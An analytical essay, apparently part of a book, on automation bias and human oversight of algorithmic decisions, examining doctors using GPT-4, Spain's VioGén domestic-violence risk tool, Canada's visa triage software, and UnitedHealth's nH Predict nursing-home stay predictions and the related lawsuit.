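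Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which could make it either easier to check or more persuasive. Experiments with doctors suggest that people can both ignore good advice and follow bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the second group, so the doctors who could consult it got little benefit from a tool that outperformed them.

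A year later, Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested the opposite mistake on 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Both groups could consult a model's advice on six cases, but the experimenters had planted errors in the advice one group received on three of them. That group scored about 73%, against 85% for the group with unaltered advice. The sample is small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those models make on their own. Still, these were trained professionals with only six cases to consider, and most benefit offices work under much less favourable conditions.

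Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, so ignoring their output does more harm. The reviewer's job is also harder, because errors that appear in one file in a hundred are more difficult to watch for than errors in every second file.

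## Police protection in Spain and visa approval in Canada

A Kentucky judge who accepted a defendant's risk score still had to choose the terms of release. Spanish police have much less to decide once they accept the risk score of a woman who has reported her partner for violence, because the interior ministry requires specific measures at each risk level. Canada's immigration department also sets in advance what follows from its software's output. The software sorts visitor visa applications and, for some, decides one of the main questions in the applicant's favour.

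Spanish officers may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, and the Canadian software may find an applicant eligible but not refuse anyone. Both rules guard against the mistake that does more harm to the person concerned. In Spain, this protection depends on an officer noticing that the software has set the risk too low, whereas in Canada a human must decide every refusal.

### From the interview to the police measures

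VioGén is the Spanish interior ministry's system for tracking cases of violence against women by current or former partners. The ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million risk assessments for about 831,500 women, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which contains the current protocol.

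A case usually begins with an interview at a police station. The officer then fills in a form called the VPR, from the Spanish for "police risk assessment". The version in Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the ministry's manual for officers, has 35 indicators. They cover the violence so far, the man's behaviour and record, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances, such as whether she told him in the past six months that she wants to leave. Under the current protocol, the officer marks each indicator "yes", "no" or "not known", and the woman never fills in the form. The officer should check her account against witnesses, relatives, documents and the man's own version. An assessment must be completed before the woman leaves the station. The officer then has up to 72 hours to redo it as information comes in, and the last version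 goes to the court.

A formula turns the answers into a risk level. It adds them up using a preset weight for each answer, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the summary of an outside audit by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén, declined to disclose the exact formula. According to the protocol, the formula is not adjusted using new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed as the system runs.

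Each level brings its own measures on top of those for the levels below it.

| Risk level | Main police measures | Routine reassessments after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A 24-hour police contact, safety advice, calls or visits; a request that the man hand in any licensed weapons | Within 90 days, or 60 if a court measure is in force |
| Medium | An interview in person, occasional surveillance of her home, workplace and children's school, company to court if there is a risk | Within 30 days |
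| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection, intensive surveillance of the man, officers at the children's school | Within 72 hours |

Officers may add measures but not omit any. If a measure requires more than an officer can order, the officer must tell whoever controls the staff and record the problem in VioGén.

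For routine reassessments, officers use a second form, the VPER, which also includes indicators of improvement, such as the man having kept his distance. In the 2020 version, the officer enters the woman's own estimate of her risk and whether the officer agrees with it, so a human opinion becomes one of the inputs. At medium risk and above, officers normally complete the first VPER after the court's first ruling on protection and no later than 15 days after the VPR. If the man attacks her again or breaches a court order, the officer uses the VPR again.

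People therefore gather the information and carry out the measures, while software analyzes the information and, through the attached list, largely determines which measures are chosen. The program also produces a report for the judge and prosecutor, who decide on restraining orders. A judge can disregard the risk level. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's court for gender violence, says she sometimes grants orders to women at the lowest levels and sometimes sees no danger at medium or high. In 2016 another judge refused a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He stabbed her to death about a month later, according to a New York Times investigation that The Star carried in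 August 2024.

### Officers may raise the level but not lower it

Under the protocol's general definitions, officers can "modify" the result and make the final decision, whether or not they agree with the software. The two operative clauses are narrower. After a VPR or a VPER, officers may raise the level if they consider it necessary for the woman's protection, based on signs that the form's indicators don't capture, but they may not lower it. This restriction predates the present system, since it was already in the 2020 manual.

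The protocol defines an "actuarial" tool as one whose result professionals may not change, and classes both forms as "semi-actuarial" because officers can change their results. But the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's current public description of VioGén, *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, calls it an actuarial model and doesn't mention that officers can raise the risk level.

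Neither clause requires the officer to write down why he raised a level. He may add observations, and Eticas has recommended that a written professional justification accompany every score. Formally, this override is easier than the one in Mrs Dunn's housing office, which took a justification and a supervisor's signature. The greater burden is on staffing, because raising a case to extreme commits the police to guarding one woman day and night. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander in Seville, told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive there every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Raising a level adds to the workload of the officer's colleagues, but the woman bears the risk if he wrongly leaves it unchanged.

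Software can also raise the risk level. Since 2019 a second calculation, the H-scale, has reviewed cases that the first formula put at the lower levels and moved some up if they resembled earlier killings. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change. The 2020 manual describes the scale's validation results as satisfactory but advises caution because lethal violence is hard to estimate.

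The ban on lowering is reasonable because it stops officers from reducing a woman's risk level when they doubt her story or their unit is short-staffed that night. But police time is limited, and a level that is too high ties up officers whom another woman may need more. Nobody on the spot can override such a mistake before the next reassessment. At extreme risk, the first VPER can come as late as 15 days after the VPR, and only later ones must follow within 72 hours, so a level that starts too high can tie up a round-the-clock guard for two weeks.

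A larger weakness is that the ban covers only the output, while the same officer supplies the input. An officer who wrongly enters "no" can lower the rating without overriding it, even when acting in good faith. Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, told the New York Times that she repeatedly received a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Some of the officers knew her personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection. When Lobna Hemid reported her husband near Madrid in January 2022, a police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said the police never interviewed them. The police accepted VioGén's rating of low risk, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

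In both cases the form was missing information because the officer didn't have it, and the officer would have needed that same information to raise the level. Letting reviewers override a result does little to correct errors caused by what the reviewers themselves don't know.

### VioGén 2 and the 2025 protocol

The present protocol took effect on 30 June 2025, together with a rebuilt platform called VioGén 2. The officials responsible had concluded in 2023 that the old platform could not be modified any further, according to a February 2025 statement by Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. The new platform has additional indicators and recalibrated formulas, which the ministry says reduce the risk of error, though its statement includes no figures.

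VioGén 2 also connects to databases covering prisons, courts, police complaints and electronic tags, and to the Catalan and Basque systems. This may be the most useful change, because a record of an earlier conviction doesn't depend on what a frightened woman tells the police. These databases can't help much if nobody has reported the man before. Hemid, for example, had never called the police until the attack in January 2022.

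The most visible change is the removal of the lowest category, *no apreciado*, which English reports translate as "negligible" or "unappreciated". The ministry says the name conflicted with cases in which women with this rating later suffered serious attacks. The category had meant the level of risk in the general population. "Low" now means the risk of the average woman among victims.

In Navarre, a region in the north, 791 of the 1,956 active cases were in the lowest category, "no appreciable risk", in February 2025, and another 781 were at low risk. If all 791 moved up to low risk, about 80% of the region's cases would now be in that category. The new label could still matter to a judge, since the police can no longer report that they found no appreciable risk. But the label alone guarantees a woman little extra help, because the compulsory measures at low risk begin with the same information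 and assistance that any other citizen would get.

She may gain more from the rules on closing cases, some of which come from earlier instructions. Police can normally close a low-risk case only if they have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed her after the court's first ruling. If her level was medium or above at any time in the past three months, they must first supervise the case for at least another three months. If the first assessment put her at medium or high risk with a warning of possible lethal violence, the officer must wait at least seven days before the first VPER, so that the level can't fall sharply during a critical week.

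### What a 95% acceptance rate shows

Spanish police keep the software's risk level in about 95% of cases, according to officials who spoke to the New York Times for its 2024 investigation. Eticas also cites this figure. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC trace it to a 2014 study, which would make it older than the H-scale and VioGén 2, so it may no longer be accurate.

Critics treat the figure as evidence that officers have handed the decision to an algorithm. Eticas concludes that it is the system that decides which protection each woman gets. That may be true, but an acceptance rate can't prove it. Suppose police assess 100 cases, the software gets 10 of them wrong, and officers change five. Let $w$ be the number of wrong outputs, $k$ the number of changes, and $h$ the number of changes that put a wrong output right. The other $k-h$ changes spoil a correct output, so the number of errors left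 is

$$(w-h) + (k-h) = w + k - 2h$$

If all five of the officers' changes correct an error, five errors remain. If officers pick the five cases at random, on average only 0.5 changes correct an error and 4.5 introduce one, which leaves 14 errors, compared with ten without review. The acceptance rate is 95% in both cases. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the changes are right.

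The acceptance rate means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong, and the one-way rule makes it even harder to interpret. Suppose six of the ten wrong levels are too low and four are too high. A perfect officer would raise the six but leave the four alone, because the rules forbid lowering them. The officer's acceptance rate would be 94%, almost the same as the rate that alarms the critics. But if 30 levels in 100 were too low, an acceptance rate of 95% would be damning however skilful the officers were, because at least 25 women would remain underprotected.

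Nobody outside the ministry has such an estimate. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how police and courts use the tool, because the studies haven't been done. Tracking what happens after overrides wouldn't be enough, since a woman whose level an officer raises also gets more protection. If nobody attacks her, the officer may have been wrong to raise the level, or the extra protection may have worked. Bail researchers face a similar problem with defendants who stay in jail.

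Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggested to the New York Times that people should record their own judgement before they see the machine's output. Police could try this on a random sample of cases. If officers often wrote "high" beforehand and then accepted "low", that would be direct evidence of deference. If their own levels mostly matched the software's, the 95% acceptance rate would be much weaker evidence of deference, though officers trained on VioGén's indicators might have learnt to assess cases the way the formula does.

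### The homicides and the ministry's defence

The New York Times examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year between 2010 and 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of these women as negligible or low risk. The ministry counted 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007 but declined to disclose their risk levels.

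The score appears to carry information about lethal danger, even though 55 of the 98 women killed (56%) had been rated in the two lowest categories, which received the least protection. In 2024 those categories contained about 83% of the 92,000 active cases. If that share held throughout, the remaining 17% of cases accounted for 44% of the deaths, and a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. This comparison is rough because it sets one year's active cases against deaths over many years and under several versions of the form. Protection may also have prevented some killings at the higher levels.

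The ministry's main defence is that homicide is too rare to predict well. The 247 deaths are about 0.03% of 814,000 women. Even a test that caught 90% of future victims and wrongly flagged only 5% of other women would flag about 40,900 women to find 222. The argument holds for homicide but not for repeat violence in general. By the ministry's own figures, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported that their partner had harmed them again.

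The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. Both would be good reasons to exclude a case from the count, and the ministry could show how many cases they affect by publishing the risk levels and dates for all 247. It calls VioGén's contribution to reducing violence an "incontestable fact" and points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But police training, courts and reporting habits could also have changed over those years, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect.

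Validation studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC). For VioGén, this is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who is not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. *Risk Posed by Different Intimate Partner Violence Offender Types* (González-Álvarez, Soldino and colleagues, 2022) cites 0.658 for version 4.0 of the first form, about the same as the average of 0.657 it cites for comparable tools internationally. This means the first form ranked such a pair correctly about two times in three. The reassessment form did much better, at about 0.82, perhaps because officers know more about a case by then. Both VioGén figures are for versions that police no longer use, and people who work on VioGén for the ministry produced the main study behind them. Protection could also make the score look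 less accurate than it is, if it prevents attacks on the women with the highest scores.

Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit from 2018 onwards. The ministry didn't accept, so Eticas audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, using interviews with survivors and public data, including court data on killings. Over 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, and only 35% knew their risk level. Eticas also counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported their partner but had not been given a risk level that brought police protection.

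López Ossorio dismissed the audit because Eticas hadn't used VioGén's data. "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" he asked the BBC. He is right that interviews and a list of deaths can't give an error rate. They could also hardly establish Eticas's claim that the system gives only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle. The protocol also counts against that claim because it rules out cut-offs that adjust themselves, though officials may have had staffing in mind when they set them. But Eticas lacked the data because the ministry hadn't given it access, and the interviews are good evidence of how reliable the answers are, which the data wouldn't show. López Ossorio also objects that an outside audit could endanger the women in the system. A confidential audit inside the ministry, as Eticas first proposed, would seem to meet much of that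 concern.

In 2020 Escarraman's family won a court verdict that the state had failed to assess her risk adequately and to protect her. Lina, a woman in Benalmádena whom VioGén had rated at medium risk, died in a fire at her home in February 2025, and police arrested her former partner. People on social media then attacked the judge who had refused her a restraining order. Whether that blame was fair depends on the evidence that reached the court, because a judge, unlike the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, has full authority to depart from the score. Lina died after about three weeks, before the 30-day deadline for police to follow up a medium-risk case.

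### Canada's software can approve but not refuse

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses software to sort applications from abroad for temporary resident visas, which tourists and visiting relatives may need. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official account of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

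The software first sorts applications into tiers by complexity. For some applications, it then finds the person eligible, meaning that they meet the requirements for a visit, such as having enough money and being likely to leave at the end of it. An officer still checks admissibility, which means whether something such as a criminal record bars the person from Canada, and may reopen the eligibility finding if other information casts doubt on it. For all other applications, an officer decides eligibility. An officer makes the final decision on every application, including every refusal.

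A human is therefore in the loop for every visa. When the software has passed an applicant on eligibility, however, the officer is only on the loop for that part of the decision and has no particular reason to re-examine the applicant's finances.

In Spain, a level that is too low takes effect unless an officer notices. In Canada, if the software fails to recognise an eligible applicant, the application goes to an officer. The applicant loses time and the officer may wrongly refuse her, but the design is much safer against refusal by computer because she gets a human judgement by default.

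Software that finds some applicants eligible and leaves the rest to officers can still treat people unequally. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 applicants who all deserve a visa, and officers wrongly refuse 10% of the people whose eligibility they assess. If the software passes 600 of the first group and 200 of the second, officers will wrongly refuse 40 people in the first group and 80 in the second, even though the software refuses nobody and the officers treat everyone alike. Checking the refusals for bias wouldn't reveal the cause, which is that the software spared more of the first group an officer's assessment.

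### The impact assessment, the peer review and the applicants

Canadian federal bodies assess such systems with a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about ways of reducing them, and the answers determine an impact level from 1 to 4. IRCC's visa system was rated level 2, "moderate", which requires measures including peer review, basic bias testing, human override and a means of recourse. The department answered that the system would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms because, it said, the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings, and it follows the law.

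Das and colleagues find that the questionnaire provides little information. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a longer explanation, and many of the documents it mentions, including those on bias testing, are not public. The department gives few details about which facts about an applicant determine the tier. It mentions tests for gender bias but says little about nationality or wealth, where a gap like the one in the example above would be most likely to appear.

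The National Research Council, a federal research body, peer-reviewed the model and supplied more technical detail. The model is a decision tree, which assigns a file to a category through a series of simple questions. Refusals were a relatively small share of past cases, so the developers used fewer of the approvals in training to keep them from outweighing the refusals. If the refusals in the data were officers' own decisions, as seems likely, the model will have learnt any habits those officers had. The reviewers praised the method's clarity and supported retraining the model every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, and the department replied that it preferred trees because people can explain them. This exchange is a modest example of accountability in Bovens's sense, because an outside body raised a question and the department gave a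 reasoned answer, although Das and colleagues mention no consequences that the reviewers could have imposed.

A model that experts can explain was little help to the applicants. In September 2025, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada, and about 5% of them dealt directly with these visas. People tried to work out how much money in the bank was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up and whether relatives should apply together. One asked why a friend who had declared C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover was refused for insufficient funds. Others compared waiting times, and a pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused wondered whether to reapply for them before her due date in November. Das and colleagues argue that the official assessment overlooks waiting as a form of harm, which seems a fair criticism when a visit is tied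 to a birth.

The posts provide little evidence about the software, because people with simple, quick approvals have less reason to write and applicants can't know which tier their files were in. By the department's account, an officer must have refused the man with the stopover, so his case is, if anything, evidence about officers. Das and colleagues also infer that faster processing mainly helps people whose cases were already easy. That is plausible, but the software also saves officers time, which could shorten the queue for everyone else. Comparing waiting times for each tier before and after the system was introduced would show which happened.

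### Do hidden rules keep officers independent?

IRCC doesn't tell its officers which rules the software uses to sort applications or find people eligible, and gives them no information about the software's analysis of a file. Das and colleagues describe this as insulating the officers' discretion from the algorithm's direct influence. Canadian officers can't defer to a score they never see, whereas Spanish officers see the risk level before deciding whether to change it. A Dane County commissioner also saw the bail recommendation before making a decision.

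Hiding the rules from officers protects them from one kind of influence, but the sorting is much harder to hide, and they may still learn something from the way a file arrives. If eligibility is already settled, the officer knows that a person or the software found the applicant convincing. If he has to assess eligibility himself and knows that the software passes many of the easy cases, he can guess that this one didn't qualify. Even if he doesn't guess this, he will refuse a larger share of his files because the easy approvals have been removed, and he may come to expect problems in every file.

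Secrecy also makes errors in the rules harder to find. If a rule passed applicants on the basis of an outdated document, officers who knew the rule might notice after a few weeks, but those who didn't would see only unrelated files. Officers also can't explain to an applicant why her case took the slower route. The department makes it harder for officers to check the software so that the software influences them less. For refusals, that trade-off is probably worthwhile, because those decisions most need a fresh look.

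An officer can be unaware of the software's sorting rules and still not judge an application carefully. Since 2018 the department has also used Chinook, a separate tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses applications into summaries so that officers can process them faster. The department maintains that Chinook isn't AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes rely on the summaries instead of the full file, and that the refusals are generic.

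The peer review mainly covered how the developers built the model and contained little on how officers decide, so it leaves open whether their decisions are independent. IRCC could test this by mixing a random sample of applications that the software would have passed, unmarked, into the officers' ordinary work. If officers refused many of them, either the software passes too many applications or the officers have grown too suspicious. A second officer could help determine which by reviewing the same files without time pressure.

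## Health insurance in the United States: staff measured against a prediction

Canada's immigration department hides its software's analysis from the officers who decide on visas, whereas the American company naviHealth, which manages patients' care after hospital for health insurers, showed its staff a computer's prediction of how long each patient would stay in a nursing home. According to reporters who obtained internal documents, managers judged staff by how closely the actual stays matched the predictions. Employees whose patients kept staying longer than predicted could lose their jobs, even though the software could not cut off payment for anyone's care and the company maintains that it never decided coverage.

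Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member and the insurer pays for the care. One of the largest insurers is UnitedHealthcare, whose parent company, UnitedHealth Group, has owned naviHealth since 2020. A patient who leaves hospital after a stroke or a bad fall may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) puts the average cost of such a stay under traditional Medicare at about $14,650 in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. Because a Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed amount per member, it saves money when a patient goes home early, provided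 she doesn't soon return to hospital.

### From the prediction to the last day of payment

naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with earlier ones. It draws on about six million of them, according to the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Its report estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will get, how far she will recover and what help she will need at home.

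UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn statements filed with it give the most detailed account of what happens next. The central figure is the care coordinator, a nurse or therapist whom the press usually calls a case manager.

| Step | Who acts | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Care coordinator | Reads the prediction, prepares for the patient's discharge and sets a date for reviewing the stay |
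| Review | Care coordinator | Extends the stay or refers the case to a medical director, but can't end payment |
| Decision | Medical director, a physician | Continues or ends payment under Medicare's criteria |
| Appeal | Patient | Asks for a review; otherwise payment stops on the date in the notice |

About 1,500 coordinators handle current stays. About 122 medical directors decide disputed requests for admission and the cases that coordinators refer to them. Medicare's test is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a facility can provide.

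Federal rules require a physician or another suitably qualified health professional to review a case before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In February 2024, the Medicare agency also told insurers that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. Since 2025, a California statute has reserved such refusals for licensed clinicians. Every such denial therefore has a human in the loop. But once a medical director ends payment, the decision stands unless the patient appeals, and she has a few days at most to do so before she has to leave or pay the bill herself.

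The coordinator can decide in the patient's favour but not against her, much as a Spanish police officer may raise a risk level but not lower it. This protects the patient less than it seems to, because a coordinator who declines to extend a stay refers the case to a medical director, who can end payment. Suppose 100 patients reach their review date. Coordinators refer 20 of them, and the directors end payment for half, or 10 patients. If coordinators come under pressure to shorten stays, they may refer 60. Many of these patients have a stronger case for staying, so the directors end payment for only a third, but that is 20 patients. Denials have doubled, even though the directors deny a smaller share of cases and never looked at the prediction. UnitedHealth's statement that only physicians deny care can therefore be true even if the software affects who is denied it.

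There is also evidence that at least one medical director did look at the prediction. Ross and Herman, reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained records on a patient called Walter, for whom nH Predict had estimated a stay of 16.6 days. Two days before the payment denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when she or he asserted that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. The Senate subcommittee describes what is presumably the same case, from June 2019, and reports the patient's lawyer as saying that the denial came on the 17th day. UnitedHealth had not yet bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer, so the case can't establish how UnitedHealth's own members fared.

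UnitedHealth Group maintains that medical directors decide without relying on nH Predict, but according to one of its sworn statements, from 2019 until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they sent a medical director a disputed request for admission. The report may have been used only for planning. Even so, a physician who must ignore a prediction in the file is in much the same position as Mrs Dunn's officer, who had "refuse" on his screen before he opened the payslip.

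### The one per cent target

In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. STAT found both figures in internal documents, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her both for missing the target and for falling behind on her daily caseload paperwork.

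For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five. Insurers pay for nursing homes by the day, so for any one patient a 1% margin is effectively zero. The target makes more sense as an average, and STAT's summary of its series, on the Online Journalism Awards page for *Denied by AI*, calls it an overall target. But with an average, one patient's longer stay leaves fewer days for unrelated patients. A coordinator with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, has 400 predicted days and may exceed them by four. If one patient has a setback and needs ten more days, the coordinator must find six days among the other 19 or miss the target. None of the rules on who may deny care prevents this, because the coordinator doesn't deny care but only becomes slower to extend a stay and quicker to refer it.

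*STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that managers made no allowance for differences in patients' health, and that medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued for more time. If so, a coordinator who thought the prediction was wrong had little to gain from saying so, because she bore the risk of a patient's longer stay and the reviewing physician would probably defer to the algorithm.

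nH Predict can learn from past cases how long similar patients stayed, but not how long they needed care, which makes a target like this harder to defend. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at Berkeley, told STAT that people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," he said, in a remark Futurism reprinted. The difference may matter little to a family that mainly wants a likely discharge date so it can install a handrail, but it matters a great deal once that date becomes the standard for judging whether a nurse is doing her job.

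UnitedHealth replies that the tool is a guide to help families and staff prepare for discharge, and that the coordinator sets the review dates using her own clinical judgement. That fairly describes the software, but STAT's findings concern the employer, which could have abolished the target without changing the software.

### What the denial rates can establish

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The documents show that UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over those years. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period.

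These figures, often quoted as evidence against nH Predict, count refused admissions, whereas the targets concerned patients already in a nursing home. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm didn't decide admissions. A company presentation from January 2022 describes coordinators using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, but UnitedHealthcare said the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. The timing is also unclear. According to the subcommittee, 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare, but the overall refusal rate had already risen by half between 2020 and 2021. According to UnitedHealth's sworn statements, naviHealth first provided services to the insurer in July 2019.

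Later federal data weaken the link further. naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth has sworn that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either kind of facility. If that is right, naviHealth's staff can refuse most of these requests without the tool, and banning it might change less than its critics hope.

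Other software may have contributed. In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee heard that tests of a model for sorting requests had led to faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, refusals rose because reviewers found evidence for refusal that the first review had missed. Clinicians still made the refusals, so the model's output was advice, and some of the extra refusals may well have been correct. But a tool that points reviewers to reasons for refusing will tend to raise the refusal rate whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. To find out whether decisions had become more accurate, the committee would have needed to check the approvals and refusals against an independent reading of the same files.

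### Appeals and the people who don't make them

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a known error rate of 90%. That figure is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. nH Predict produces a number of days, so its error would instead be the difference between that number and the number of days the patient needed.

The best recent data on appeals again concern admissions. Connole reports that the US health department's inspector general examined requests made to 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024, in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). Insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals. Insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals overall, and UnitedHealth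 reversed 99.7%.

A success rate of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases may be likelier to appeal. Let $a$ be the share of refusals that patients appeal and $v$ the share of appeals that succeed. If a successful appeal always means a wrong refusal and a failed one a right refusal, the share of all refusals that were wrong lies between

$$av \quad\text{and}\quad av + (1-a)$$

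The lower figure is right if everyone who accepted a refusal had a weak case, and the upper figure is right if they all had a good case. The table applies these assumptions to Healthcare Dive's rates for the three kinds of facility, taking "about one-third" as exactly a third.

| Refused admission to | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Wrong refusals, lowest to highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
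| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | about 33% | 43% | 14% to 81% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | about 33% | 36% | 12% to 79% |

The reversal rates differ enormously, but the lowest possible share of refusals that were wrong is similar in all three. We can't tell from the appeals whether insurers made mistakes at about the same rate in all three, with nursing-home patients appealing only their best cases, or were wrong about almost every nursing-home patient they refused.

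A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, either. The nursing home may have sent missing records with the appeal, or the insurer may have found it cheaper to give in. AHIP, the insurers' association, objects that the inspector general ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of this kind of care. Those variations are a reason to review requests, but they hardly explain why insurers reverse so many refusals on appeal. When an insurer concedes 99.7% of appeals, its first refusal in practice stops only the patients who don't appeal, and appealing is hard for a frail person just out of hospital.

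A random audit avoids the selection problem. The inspector general had earlier sampled refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers every kind of care and an earlier period, so it can't replace the figures for nursing homes, but it shows how much an error rate can differ from a reversal rate.

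An insurer can also use appeals data for its own purposes. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated goal of "making the correct decision early in the process". If they had sorted cases this way, the patients most likely to appeal would have received the most careful decisions, and the reversal rate would have fallen without any improvement for other patients. The Senate subcommittee gives no evidence that the company acted on the idea.

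### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two claims continue, both based on the plaintiffs' insurance contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore consider whether the insurer kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care.

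That question could be narrow or very broad. If a physician's signature is enough, UnitedHealth has a strong defence. If the promise means that physicians must have effective control, which Aghion and Tirole would call real authority, then pay, targets and the threat of dismissal are relevant evidence. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins has allowed the plaintiffs to look for that evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement, and on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It does not have to hand over the source code and data. Elkins deferred the question of whether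 nH Predict makes coverage decisions to a later stage.

The personnel records may be of limited use to the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth's own witness stated that the files generally leave out managers' notes, informal reprimands and the reasons for a dismissal, which is recorded only with a code such as "involuntary". The files could show that a coordinator lost her job, but not that she lost it because of the length of her patients' stays.

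UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations. It admits that Lokken's representatives appealed and that his later care was not covered. The company had received permission to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from awarding damages that would change a price filed with a regulator.

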